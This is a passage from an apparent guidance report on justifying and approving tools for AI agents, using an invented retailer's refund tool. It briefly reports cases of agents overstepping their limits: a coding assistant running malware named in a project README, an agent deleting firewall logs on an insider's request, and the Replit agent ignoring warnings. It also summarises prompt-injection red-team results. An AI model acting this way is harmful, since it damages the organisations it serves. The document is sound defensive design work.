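2. **Would it give any agent that uses it all three of Meta's properties?** If so, it needs a full justification that covers the agent's whole set of tools.
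3. **Does it have any of those properties alone?** If so, it gets a light review, in which a second person confirms its permissions and destinations and records which agents may use it.
4. **Is the answer to every question no?** The registry admits the tool automatically, with a named owner.

Most of the first question follows the list of actions for which Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, want human approval: payments, external emails, destructive operations and changes of privilege. The procedure gives these results for three common tools:

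| Tool and setting | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only query on a public product catalogue | Automatic admission | No private data and no changes |
| Read-only query on customer records | Light review | Private data |
| The same query, for an agent that also reads outside email and fetches any web page | Full justification | The agent would have all three properties |
| Fetcher limited to the company's own published manuals | Automatic admission | Trusted text and fixed destinations |
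| Fetcher for any web page | Light review | Untrusted text, and requests can carry data out |
| Shell in a disposable sandbox with no network or credentials | Light review | It changes only disposable files, if the sandbox holds |
| Shell on a developer's laptop | Full justification | It can do whatever the developer's account can do |

The same database query is classified in three different ways, depending on which data it reads and which agent uses it, so a tool's tier cannot be a permanent property of its code. Someone also has to check that the login is read-only. Even with a read-only login, the tool can do some harm. Khoo and colleagues list overwhelming a database with inefficient or repeated queries among their example risks.

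The web fetcher is the hardest of the three tools to classify. It has two of Meta's properties on its own, so adding almost any source of private data means the agent needs full justification. The support-agent theft depended on a web fetcher, so this requirement is reasonable even though it may seem harsh for a tool that downloads pages.

A shell clearly needs full justification, but whether to approve it is harder to decide. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a coding assistant with web access whose user asks it to find and set up a popular Python project. The project's introductory file contains an instruction to download and run a malicious program, and the assistant uses its shell to comply. A tool that needs full justification can still be approved. A sponsor could explain that the assistant needs a shell to run tests and propose running it in a sandbox. For a legitimate tool, that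 is a better outcome than the automatic refusal that ToolGuardian gave the terminal controller.

### Under-declaration, splitting and low thresholds

Sponsors have a reason to leave things out of their answers, since a fuller answer may mean more work, and they can also make honest mistakes. MCP's self-declared labels have the same weakness, and ToolGuardian's result for descriptions alone suggests they may offer little protection against a deliberately deceptive tool. The reviewer should take as many answers as possible from the login's actual permissions, the network rules and a trial run, and use the sponsor's form as a cross-check.

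A mismatch between the form and the evidence is itself a reason to move the tool up a tier. But trial runs show only the behaviour that the test triggers, and source analysis is impossible when the supplier does not release the code. A company can partly make up for these gaps by fully reviewing a random sample of the tools it has admitted automatically.

A developer can also split a tool to keep each part below a threshold. If refunds above £200 need a full justification, two tools that each refund £150 of the same order avoid it, and so does one such tool that an agent calls twice. The problem is harder to notice in the "propose" tier. If an agent can draft a change with one tool and merge it with another, no human reviews the change and the pair amounts to an "act" tool.

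Fifty tools make 19,600 possible sets of three, which is too many to check by hand. Tagging each tool in the registry with Meta's three properties and combining the tags for each agent can avoid most of that work. The tags would not catch the split refund, because it involves no private data. To catch it, the reviewer has to set the threshold on the total an agent can refund in a day across all its tools.

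Thresholds can also be so low that nearly everything needs a review, as with ToolGuardian's treatment of the weather lookup. Requiring full justification for every tool that changes something would have a similar effect. That rule would cover over a third of Stein's public tools, including file editors, but would still miss the read-only tools in the support-agent theft. Low thresholds lengthen the review queue, and OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives.

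An organisation can test its thresholds by running the procedure on its existing tools before making it compulsory. If most of them need a full justification, it should usually narrow the tools before it relaxes the questions. For instance, it could replace an open web fetcher with one that opens only addresses from an approved list. The agent could then no longer write customers' details into an address it made up, and several agents might drop to light review.

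## Stating the business need and the alternatives considered

The running example from here on is an invented retailer whose customer-support agent can answer questions about orders but cannot issue refunds. The head of support asks to register a tool called issue_refund, which would use an account that can refund any order up to $500. The team expects about 3,000 refund requests a month. Because the tool moves money, it needs a full justification record. The head of support, as the tool's sponsor, begins the record with the business need and the alternatives considered.

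### A need that a reviewer can test

A weak statement of need might read: "The support agent needs refund access so that we can offer a faster, smoother customer experience." Nobody could show that this is false, and it would apply equally to a tool that can refund $5,000, so it doesn't justify a limit of $500. It also defines the need as access to the tool, which rules out every alternative. The statement should describe a task, such as getting money back to customers whose parcels arrive damaged.

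A stronger statement answers six questions and says where a reviewer can check each answer. The retailer's figures below are invented too.

| Question | Sponsor's answer | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| What is the task? | Refund customers whose items arrive damaged, wrong or not at all | A sample of recent support tickets |
| Who benefits? | Those customers, and the staff who process refunds by hand | The same tickets |
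| How often does it arise? | About 3,000 times a month | Ticket counts for the last three months |
| Which operation and data does it require? | Reading one order and its delivery record, then returning money to the card that paid for it | The payment account's permissions |
| What does it cost to go without? | Six minutes of staff time per request, or 300 hours a month, and a two-day wait for customers | Staff time records and ticket dates |
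| What would show that the need has ended? | Fewer than 500 requests a month for three months, or a new returns page where customers claim refunds themselves | Ticket counts and the website team's plans |

The answer about operation and data often exposes excessive access. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A sponsor who had to name the operation would have written something like "install approved patches", and a reviewer could then have asked why that required permission to delete logs. The retailer has a similar mismatch, because its task concerns one order at a time but the account can refund any order.

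The frequency of a task can count for or against a tool. If the retailer issued five refunds a year, a person could handle them and the agent would not need standing access to the payment system. At 3,000 a month, automation would save a lot of work, but an error in the tool could repeat many times before anyone noticed.

Sponsors can easily overstate how much they would lose without the tool. The 300-hour estimate is based on staff spending six minutes on every request, so a reviewer should ask how the team measured that time. The end condition matters when the approval comes up for renewal. By then the team will be used to the tool and will have little reason to volunteer that it no longer needs it, but a threshold written down in advance will be harder to dispute.

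### Alternatives in order of authority

The alternatives field lists the options in order of how much authority they give the agent, starting with the least. The sponsor should choose the first option that meets the need. *Know Your Risks*, Stanford University's guidance on classifying agentic AI, gives the same advice: "Choose the lowest autonomy that meets the need."

Some approval forms do not ask for this comparison. *AI Tool Risk Assessment and Approval Procedure*, a template for approving AI products that staff want to use, requires the requester to supply the product's purpose, data sensitivity, privacy impact and vendor documents, but does not mention alternatives. A committee that followed it could approve a well-documented product without learning that a safer one would have met the same need.

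For issue_refund, the sponsor's comparison looks like this:

| Option | What it would mean here | Staff hours left per month | Sponsor's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Staff keep processing every refund | 300 | Rejected: customers go on waiting two days |
| Ordinary script | Software pays refunds under fixed rules | 300 | Rejected: a script already handles cancelled orders, and the 3,000 other requests depend on what the customer writes |
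| Read-only access | The agent collects the records, and staff decide and pay | 200 | Rejected: staff still spend four minutes on each request |
| Narrower tool | The agent refunds delivery charges only | 270 | Rejected: this covers 300 of the 3,000 requests |
| Draft that a person executes | The agent fills in the refund, and staff approve it | 100 | Rejected: each draft takes two minutes, and overnight requests wait until morning |
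| Access limited in time or to one user | The agent refunds only the authenticated customer's orders, up to $100 | 20 | Chosen: this covers 2,400 requests, and staff approve drafts for the other 600 |
| Full capability | The agent refunds any order up to $500 | 0 | Rejected: it saves only 20 more hours and puts every customer's orders within reach |

The reviewer must be able to check each reason for rejecting an option. "Read-only access would not meet our needs" gives the reviewer nothing to look up. The sponsor could support the claim that staff would still spend four minutes per request with a timed trial on 100 tickets, which the reviewer can ask to see or repeat. Refund codes in the order system would confirm that only 300 requests concern delivery charges.

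Sponsors are likely to give the "no agent" row less thought than it deserves. Besides leaving things as they are, it covers other changes that might reduce the number of refunds, such as packing fragile items better. The retailer's head of support has no control over packaging and may not think of it, but a reviewer from outside the team can ask. An ordinary script comes next because it has no language model to manipulate, so it applies the same rules whatever instructions a customer's email contains.

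This ranking is only approximate. A draft tool that covers any order up to $500 has a wider reach than one that refunds delivery charges, although a person has to approve each draft before any money moves. If staff approve drafts without reading them, the agent has nearly the full capability in practice. Time limits are also hard to rank against the other options. They suit a temporary need, such as four weeks of refunds after a product recall, but the retailer's requests arrive all year.

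The chosen option works only if the server takes the customer's identity from the signed-in session. If the model supplied the customer's account number as an argument, an attacker could try to make it supply someone else's.

The hardest choice is between drafts and the chosen option. The chosen option saves 80 more staff hours a month and gives customers who write at night their money at once, but it lets the agent pay out up to $100 at a time without human approval. Stanford recommends human approval for spending, so a retailer that followed its guidance would stop at drafts. A reviewer could reasonably ask the retailer to use drafts for a month first. The number of drafts that staff corrected or rejected would show how often the agent gets refunds wrong, which the sponsor cannot know yet. The case for the full capability is much weaker, since it saves only 20 hours more than the chosen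 option.

### How OpenPort handles drafts

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a gateway that turns an agent's write requests into drafts by default. With the retailer's tool behind such a gateway, a refund would go like this:

1. The agent sends the proposed refund to the gateway for a preflight check. The gateway works out what the refund would change and returns a summary with a hash, a short code computed from the details.
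2. The agent submits the refund together with the hash. The gateway checks the agent's permissions and saves the request as a draft. No money has moved.
3. A member of staff opens the draft in a separate administration system and approves or rejects it. The agent's own credentials must not be sufficient to approve a high-risk write.
4. If the member of staff approves, the gateway issues the refund and records the result against the draft.

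The hash ties an execution to the details that the gateway summarised. Zhu and colleagues define it as

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

where t is the tool, x is its arguments and I(t, x) is the gateway's summary of the impact. C writes these out in a standard form, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which gives a completely different code if any detail changes. Suppose the agent runs the preflight check on a $40 refund and then submits one for $90. The hashes will not match, and where the organisation's policy requires the check, the gateway must refuse to execute the request.

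Drafts can also go out of date. If the agent drafts a $40 refund on Monday and a colleague refunds the same customer by hand on Tuesday, approving the draft on Wednesday would pay the customer twice. Zhu and colleagues offer an optional safeguard in which the gateway fingerprints the order's state when the refund is drafted and again just before execution, and blocks execution if the two fingerprints differ.

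An organisation can also let the agent skip the draft for a limited period, which is a technical form of time-limited access. The gateway executes a request immediately only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent asked for immediate execution and did not ask for a draft.
- An administrator has enabled automatic execution for the tool, and the period has not expired.
- The tool is on the list of permitted tools, if there is such a list. An empty list rules nothing out.
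- For a high-risk tool, the request includes a justification that is not blank, and it passes any preflight and duplicate-request checks that the organisation has configured.

An otherwise authorised request that fails a condition usually becomes a draft for a person to review, so the organisation does not have to choose between blocking the agent and trusting it completely.

Zhu and colleagues tested a small reference version of OpenPort. It passed 20 unit tests, but they do not claim that it is ready for production. They did not test the safeguard against out-of-date drafts, and they had no dedicated test that a repeated request would not execute twice. A retailer would want both tests before letting the gateway handle refunds. The existing tests also cover only software behaviour, so they cannot show whether staff read the drafts they approve.

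### Written reasons in the Chrome Web Store

App stores have asked developers to justify risky permissions for years, on a much larger scale than any one company's tool registry. Although a store reviews strangers' software for the public and a security team reviews colleagues' tools for its own organisation, both have to decide whether software needs the access it requests.

The Chrome Web Store distributes extensions, small programs that add features to the Chrome browser. Google's *Fill out the privacy fields* instructs developers to describe their extension's single purpose and then write a separate justification for each permission it requests. If the extension runs code from outside its own package, they must declare and justify that too, or Google will reject the extension. Google also tells developers to remove any permissions they do not need before they continue.

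The rules behind the form resemble the order of alternatives, because Google's *Program Policies* require developers to choose the permission with the least access when more than one would work. They also forbid "future proof" requests for permissions that only an unbuilt feature might use. A sponsor who wants a $500 limit because the agent may handle larger orders next year is making the same kind of request. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced a stricter rule on data. Since 1 August 2026, Google has required any user data that an extension collects to be strictly necessary to its disclosed single purpose.

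### Google Play's restriction on texts and call logs

Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, offers the closest precedent with a published result. In October 2018 Google announced that it would restrict which apps could read or send text messages and read call logs. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, explains that existing developers had 90 days to remove the permissions or submit a declaration form. Google then began removing apps that still asked for the permissions and had no form. Its reviewers considered five things:

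- whether ordinary users would see why an app of this kind has to read all of their messages or call records
- how the feature benefits users
- how important the permission is to the app's core function
- the risks from all apps that use the data in this way
- the "availability of more narrow alternatives"

Bankhead says that many of the apps under review could use narrower interfaces instead. Some apps, for example, read text messages only to pick up the code that confirms a user's phone number. Google offers an interface that verifies the number automatically without giving the app access to the user's other messages. For phone calls, an app can open the phone's dialler with the number filled in, so the app drafts the call and the user decides whether to place it.

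Google also limits which reasons it will accept, so a persuasive justification is not enough to obtain access. If the user has not chosen an app as the default for texts, calls or voice assistance, Google may grant it a temporary exception, but only for listed uses and only where no alternative method exists. Google also lists uses that it will refuse, including call recording and market research.

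The current form requires little writing. Under Google's *Declare permissions for your app*, developers select the app's core function from a list of supported uses, provide a video that demonstrates it, and give reviewers a test login if the app requires one. Reviewers can then see whether the function exists and needs the permission. Developers must revise the form if the app later requests a new permission.

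The process also gives developers a reason to request fewer sensitive permissions. Review of a sensitive permission can take up to several weeks, whereas a developer who removes it can publish an urgent update within several hours. An organisation could similarly give a narrower version of a tool a light review, so that a sponsor who chooses it gets an answer sooner.

### Whether justification caused the 98% fall

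Ahn (2020) reports in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* that 98% fewer apps accessed text-message and call-log data after the new policy. The figure comes from Google, where Ahn was a product manager. He says the remaining 2% need the data for their core function.

Ahn does not give the number of apps with access before or after the 98% fall, or the dates he compared. 9to5Google's *Google recaps Play Store and Android app security in 2019* (2020) takes the figure to cover the first full year of enforcement, which is plausible because Ahn was reviewing 2019. The figure also counts apps, not people, so the number of users whose messages an app could read may have fallen by a larger or smaller percentage.

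The form was only one part of the policy. Google also banned most uses of the permissions, pointed developers to narrower interfaces, reviewed the remaining requests and removed apps that did not comply. Ahn credits the policy and developers who updated their apps, but does not separate out the effect of the form. There was no comparison group of developers who faced the ban without having to submit a justification, so the 98% drop in access cannot be attributed to written justification alone.

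Another Google project shows that developers will drop permissions without going through a process like this. Google's software identifies a group of similar apps and warns the developer if very few of them ask for the same permission (Google, 2020). According to Threatpost, Google warned developers that fewer than 3% of similar apps used the permission and that unnecessary requests could affect their app's visibility in the store. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers removed permissions from 59% of the apps that received a warning.

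The 59% and the 98% are not directly comparable, because they measure different things and the warning covered other permissions. Still, a comparison with similar apps and a hint of lower visibility were apparently enough to make many developers reconsider. A company with a tool registry could try the same approach before asking for a written justification. For example, it could tell the head of support that none of its other customer-facing agents can reach every customer's orders.

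### Boilerplate and refusals

Sceptics of written justification say that it produces boilerplate, because sponsors learn which phrases get approved and copy them from one record to the next. Language models make this easier, since they can write a fluent page about business value in seconds. A written requirement can also be weak. For automatic execution of a high-risk request, OpenPort requires a justification that is not blank, a condition that a single letter would satisfy. The justification is part of the agent's request, so the agent might even write it.

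The objection is right about forms that ask only for prose, but it is weaker against fields that ask for facts the reviewer can look up. A language model can invent a count of 3,000 requests a month, but the reviewer can check that count in the ticket system. Google's reviewers can likewise test the app with the login they received. Google may also remove an extension from the Chrome store after approval if its behaviour contradicts what the developer wrote in the privacy fields.

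These checks deter boilerplate only if reviewers carry them out. Reviewers don't have time to check every figure in every record, but they can pick one or two and ask for the underlying data. They should read the alternatives field with particular care because a sponsor can fill it with options designed to fail. For example, the retailer's head of support could have made the full capability look like the only serious choice by listing a tool that refunds delivery charges and leaving out drafts. Reviewers should be free to add an option and ask why it would not work.

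Reviewers also have to refuse some requests, because careful answers are wasted effort if every sponsor gets approval whatever the record says. Google's refusals, however, affected features that users had legitimate reasons to want. XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* reports that Cerberus, an app for finding lost phones, would lose the ability to receive commands by text when the phone had no internet connection, and that ACR Call Recorder would no longer be able to match recordings to phone numbers.

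Some refusals also reveal a mistake in the rules. Tasker, an app that automates tasks on a phone, initially fell outside Google's permitted uses. Its developer appealed, and Google added task automation to the exceptions, as XDA Developers' *Google's restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions are forcing some apps to abandon* reports. A sponsor inside a company needs a similar way to show that the reviewer has missed something, preferably with the same kind of evidence the record requires.

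The number of refusals is a poor measure of whether these requirements work. Google says it prevented 1.3 million apps from getting excessive or unnecessary access to sensitive data in 2024, and gives a figure of over 255,000 for 2025. The number could have dropped because developers asked for less, Google caught less, or Google counted differently. A company would learn more by keeping each sponsor's original request alongside the version that went to the reviewer. The retailer's head of support first asked for a tool that could refund any order up to $500, but after filling in the alternatives field asked for one that could refund only the authenticated customer's orders, up to $100. A count of refusals would have missed this change because no reviewer had refused anything.

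## Compensating controls and the risk that remains

The retailer's head of support now wants a tool that refunds the signed-in customer's own orders, up to $100 at a time, without staff approving each payment. Suppose the retailer requires a person to approve every payment. The next part of the justification record then has to explain what will replace that approval and how much could still go wrong.

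### What counts as a compensating control

The term "compensating controls" comes from older security practice, in which organisations start from a standard set of safeguards called a baseline. NIST's glossary defines them as controls that an organisation uses in place of baseline controls and that provide "equivalent or comparable protection".

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, the companion to the SP 800-53 catalogue, treats a substitution as appropriate when the organisation still needs the protection but the baseline control is technically infeasible, costs too much for what it achieves, or would harm the organisation's work. The organisation must explain why it could not use the original control and how the replacement meets the same requirement, and it must assess and accept the risk of the substitution. For example, a small organisation may not have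 enough staff to separate duties, so the same person might both request and approve a payment. NIST suggests more frequent audits, targeted training or stronger personnel screening instead.

The payment-card industry is stricter. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires a compensating control to meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. The control must also go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements and address any extra risk from not following the original. An assessor re-evaluates it every year.

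Neither document deals with approving agent tools, so the retailer is borrowing their method and applying it to its own rule about payments.

### The PCI DSS worksheet, applied to refunds

A company that relies on a compensating control under PCI DSS must fill in a worksheet with six fields. The fields below come from version 4.0.1, published in June 2024. That version appears to be current, since the Council mapped it to a NIST framework in July 2026, according to the list of updates accompanying Malone (2026), *Just Published*. The refund entries are invented.

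| Field | What the worksheet asks for | Entry for issue_refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Constraints | The legitimate technical or business reason for not meeting the original requirement | Nobody is on duty overnight, and approving 2,400 small refunds would take 80 staff hours a month |
| 2. Definition of compensating controls | The controls, and how they address the original objective and any increased risk | Limits of $100 per refund and 200 refunds an hour, an alert and an off switch |
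| 3. Objective | What the original control was for, and what the replacement achieves | Approval stops a wrong payment; the replacement keeps wrong payments small and ends them within half an hour |
| 4. Identified risk | Any additional risk from lacking the original control | Some wrong refunds will go out before anyone sees them |
| 5. Validation | How the company validated and tested the controls | Test calls for $101, a burst of 201 calls and a timed alert drill |
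| 6. Maintenance | The processes that keep the controls working | The payments team repeats the tests every quarter and after each change |

The objective field exposes a weakness in the sponsor's case, because approval can prevent a wrong payment while the replacement only limits the loss. A PCI assessor might well decide that this isn't a similar level of defence. The sponsor would have to argue that a small, capped loss is acceptable, rather than that the protection is equivalent.

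The reviewer could also challenge the constraint. In slides on version 4.0, the PCI Security Standards Council says that business convenience to please customers is not a constraint, and faster overnight refunds look a lot like convenience. The sponsor would find NIST's test easier to meet, because cost and harm to operations count. NIST's test is probably more practical for agent tools, since organisations adopt most of them to save time. The stricter PCI test is still useful because it could prompt the reviewer to ask what it would cost to have one person approve refunds at night.

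The PCI Security Standards Council published further guidance in June 2026. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* states that an assessor who helped design or implement a control cannot assess it. The retailer could apply the same rule to the $100 limit by having someone other than its developer test whether the tool refuses $101.

### When the team simply skipped a duty

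Suppose the retailer's policy also requires logs for every tool that moves money, and the refund team forgot to set them up. The team can't offer the $100 limit as compensation, because nothing prevented it from keeping logs and a cap on refunds doesn't record who received one. PCI DSS says that a compensating control cannot address a requirement that a company missed in the past, and the Council's slides say that poor planning is not a valid reason to use one. The team has to turn the logs on, and the record should list them as missing until then.

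Even once the logs exist, they do not compensate for the lack of human approval, because every payment tool needs them anyway. The standard gives the example of administrators' passwords that travel across a network without encryption. Locking an account after several failed log-ins does not compensate for this, because the standard already requires such locks and they do not stop someone from intercepting a password. A control that the standard requires elsewhere, but not for the item under review, may count as a compensating control.

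Narrow permissions can also be a requirement rather than a compensating control. PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* applies the standard's least-privilege requirement to AI systems. The retailer therefore arguably has to restrict access to the signed-in customer's own orders anyway, so that restriction is not listed in the second field above.

### The main controls and how they fail

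A justification record can draw on eight common kinds of control. The organisation's baseline determines whether each one is a compensating control or simply a requirement.

| Control | What it stops | How it fails | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted arguments | A single call with a dangerous value | Many permitted calls add up, or the server never checks the value | Refused test calls just past each limit |
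| Spending and rate limits | A fast or expensive run of calls | The count starts again with each session | A burst test across several sessions |
| Isolated execution | Code that tries to reach other files, passwords or programs | The sandbox has a flaw, or someone left a password inside it | The settings, and a failed attempt to read a dummy password |
| Outbound network limits | Data going to an unapproved address | The data leaves through an approved one | A refused connection to an unlisted site |
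| Short-lived credentials | Later use of a stolen token | The thief uses it before it expires | A refused call with an expired token |
| Per-call approval | A bad action that a person recognises | The person approves out of habit or cannot see the effect | The share of planted bad requests that staff reject |
| Logging with alerts | Harm that would otherwise continue unnoticed | Nobody is on duty, or the alert threshold is too high | A timed drill, including one at night |
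| Rollback | Lasting damage to data or settings | The money or data has already left | A completed restore on a test copy |

The safest way to restrict an argument is to remove it. The refund server already takes the customer's identity from the signed-in session, and it can send the money back to the card that paid, so the model doesn't need to supply either. The model still supplies the order number and the amount. The server should check the amount against both the $100 limit and the unrefunded balance of that order. It also needs a limit on the total refunded per order, or five calls for $100 could refund a $500 purchase without approval. The model can exceed a maximum stated in the tool's description or schema unless software enforces it.

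A Microsoft toolkit checks each tool call and its arguments against written rules before it runs. As of April 2026, the toolkit could not yet detect when a series of individually permitted calls did harm together. Spending limits partly fill that gap because they apply to the total across calls. Podala Narasimha adds circuit breakers, which halt an agent after repeated failures or refusals and hand the problem to a person. These also help when there is no attacker, such as when an agent keeps restarting a service when the fault is in a database.

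The refund tool does not run code, but a coding assistant with a shell needs isolated execution. Ordinary containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a single kernel flaw may let code escape. Podala Narasimha recommends a temporary sandbox for each session, with an additional kernel boundary, no credentials and usually no outside network access. The agent itself can reach only listed addresses, but these must include the model provider's, so anything the agent reads may still go there.

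Isolation also takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability has to be configured.

Short-lived credentials make a stolen token less useful. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the agent, and the tool allows only actions that both are permitted to take. These credentials help much less against prompt injection, because an attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need to steal its token, and the agent will keep obtaining new ones.

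Logs and alerts work only if someone can act on them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include time-to-contain in their proposed security metrics. For the refund tool, this is the time from the first wrong payment until the tool stops paying. The off switch Podala Narasimha describes revokes the agent's credentials, ends its gateway sessions and cuts its network access in one rehearsed action. Rollback can then restore a changed record, but the retailer cannot count on recovering money it has paid out.

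### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker

The easiest control to add is an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never refund more than $100", but this leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, as SaaStr's warnings to the Replit agent did. If the server enforces the limit, it will reject a $101 refund regardless of what the customer's email contains.

Microsoft tested prompt-only safety rules with 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid. It reports a violation rate of 26.67%, which it describes as more than one in four adversarial scenarios. That would be 12 of the 45. The test was small and internal, and Microsoft used it to introduce its own toolkit.

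Newer models can resist manipulation much better than that. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents available in July 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the company's latest models without additional safeguards, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the comparison, and OpenAI had updated its automated reviewer by the time the results came out. The tests also measured resistance to injected instructions, not obedience to a spending rule. But a difference this large suggests that a company relying on the prompt could weaken its protection just by changing models.

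Some controls outside the model can also make errors of judgement. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier, a program that judges whether each proposed action looks dangerous. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it, the classifier initially missed 12% of the attacks. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell to 7%. Apollo built these synthetic attacks to find weaknesses, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

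A check that an amount is no more than $100 needs no such judgement. It can still fail because of a bug, a wrong setting or a request that bypasses the server, but a persuasive email won't change the result. A classifier is more useful for questions that have no exact rule, such as whether a customer's story about a broken vase is plausible.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts may start approving them without reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands.

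Anthropic ran a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support a product that shows fewer prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own systems. That would help explain the low overall rate, but it less easily explains why the rate fell as the prompts accumulated. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

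Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance.

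The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. The reported figures imply that about 60% of those actions ran, compared with about 40% for people who approved each action separately. Most participants had put off the decision by choosing "ask", which accounted for 114 of the 140 rules. Users approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. Some may have wanted the extra help, so inattention may not explain every approval. Still, the result suggests that "ask a human" is a weak condition if the sponsor's record doesn't say what the human should check.

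Approval prompts can also fail because they show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, automatic approval to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31. One such prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

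Officials disagree about how much human involvement is practical. MeriTalk (2026) reports that at an event in October, a US Customs and Border Protection official said a human always has to be in the loop. An Agriculture Department official doubted that agencies could sustain this with their current resources.

Designers can make approvals more useful in several ways. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that interrupt only when an action crosses a sandbox boundary, and others that ask for approval of a whole plan. Claude Code users push back more often on plans, rejecting 39% of them compared with only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than dangerous ones.

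The retailer's design already cuts approvals from about 100 a day to 20, because only the larger refunds become drafts. Each draft should show the order, its delivery record and any earlier refunds. The retailer could plant a few false claims among the drafts each month and count how many the staff reject. Until it has that number, it should not assume that approval catches most mistakes.

### How much the refund tool could lose

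For a fault or attack that makes wrong payments as fast as the tool allows, the sponsor can estimate the largest loss:

maximum exposure = calls per hour × hours until stopped × maximum loss per call

| Version | Calls per hour | Hours until stopped | Maximum loss per call | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 3,600 | 2 | $500 | $3.6 million |
| With controls | 200 | 0.5 | $100 | $10,000 |

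All of these inputs are invented, but in this example the rate limit reduces exposure 18-fold, the lower refund limit five-fold and the faster response four-fold.

The rate limit is also looser than it needs to be. The tool should handle 2,400 refunds a month, or three to four an hour on average, so the limit of 200 an hour is about sixty times the normal rate. A limit of 20 would leave room for busy periods and reduce the exposure to $1,000. Requests above the limit could become drafts.

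The half-hour is the least certain input because it depends on how quickly a person responds. If an alert arrives at midnight and nobody acts until eight in the morning, the exposure is 200 × 8 × $100 = $160,000. A daily cap of $8,000 would limit the loss over those eight hours to that amount. The cap allows 80 refunds of $100, so it would not interfere with refunds on an average day.

The bound fails if an attacker or a fault can bypass a limit. If the server counts calls separately for each session, ten sessions could pay out $100,000 in half an hour. The risk is greater if the agent can reach the payment provider directly, because none of the server's limits would apply and the account behind the tool can still refund any order up to $500.

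The formula also leaves out small losses that never look like an incident. A customer who lies about a damaged $40 order may pass every check. Podala Narasimha notes more generally that policy can block known bad arguments but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise. If the agent wrongly paid 5% of its 2,400 monthly refunds at an average of $40, the retailer would lose $4,800 a month without triggering an alert and exceed the $10,000 bound within three months.

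### Controls that fail together

Suppose a fraud filter and a human approver each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two and claim that only 1% will get through. That is correct only if the approver is just as good at catching the attacks that the filter missed:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(approver misses, given that the filter missed)

| Approver's miss rate on attacks that passed the filter | Attacks that both miss |
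|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (they fail together) | 10% |

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check of whether human reviewers and the classifier fail independently. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those, or 5%. They refused 137 of the 937 that the classifier caught, or 15%. If the two had failed independently, people would have refused about 16 of the 116. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software.

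Controls can fail together for more ordinary reasons. The $100 limit and the hourly limit may sit in the same settings file, where one bad update could remove both. An approver who reads only the agent's summary of a claim relies on the same model that a malicious email may already have manipulated. The approver's check adds little unless they see the original delivery record.

Placing controls in different systems helps, but they can still miss the same harmful action. Podala Narasimha enforces one rule twice, at the gateway and again at the Kubernetes server that carries out changes. The second check still works if an agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. However, both sample rules block reducing a service to zero copies but not to one. Cutting a busy service from forty copies to one could cause an outage, and in production only the human approver could catch it.

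NIST recommends checking groups of controls that serve the same purpose to see whether one control's failure can be traced to another's. Without evidence that the controls fail independently, the sponsor should claim no more than the better control achieves alone. In this example, the sponsor would report a 10% miss rate instead of 1%. The retailer could make the controls less dependent on each other by setting the daily cap with the payment provider, if the provider offers one, under a login that the refund team doesn't have.

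### Writing down the residual risk

"Residual risk: low" gives the risk owner nothing to accept or dispute. A useful entry states what can happen, how large the loss could be if the controls work, and what changes if the least reliable one fails. For the original limits, before any daily cap, the sponsor could write:

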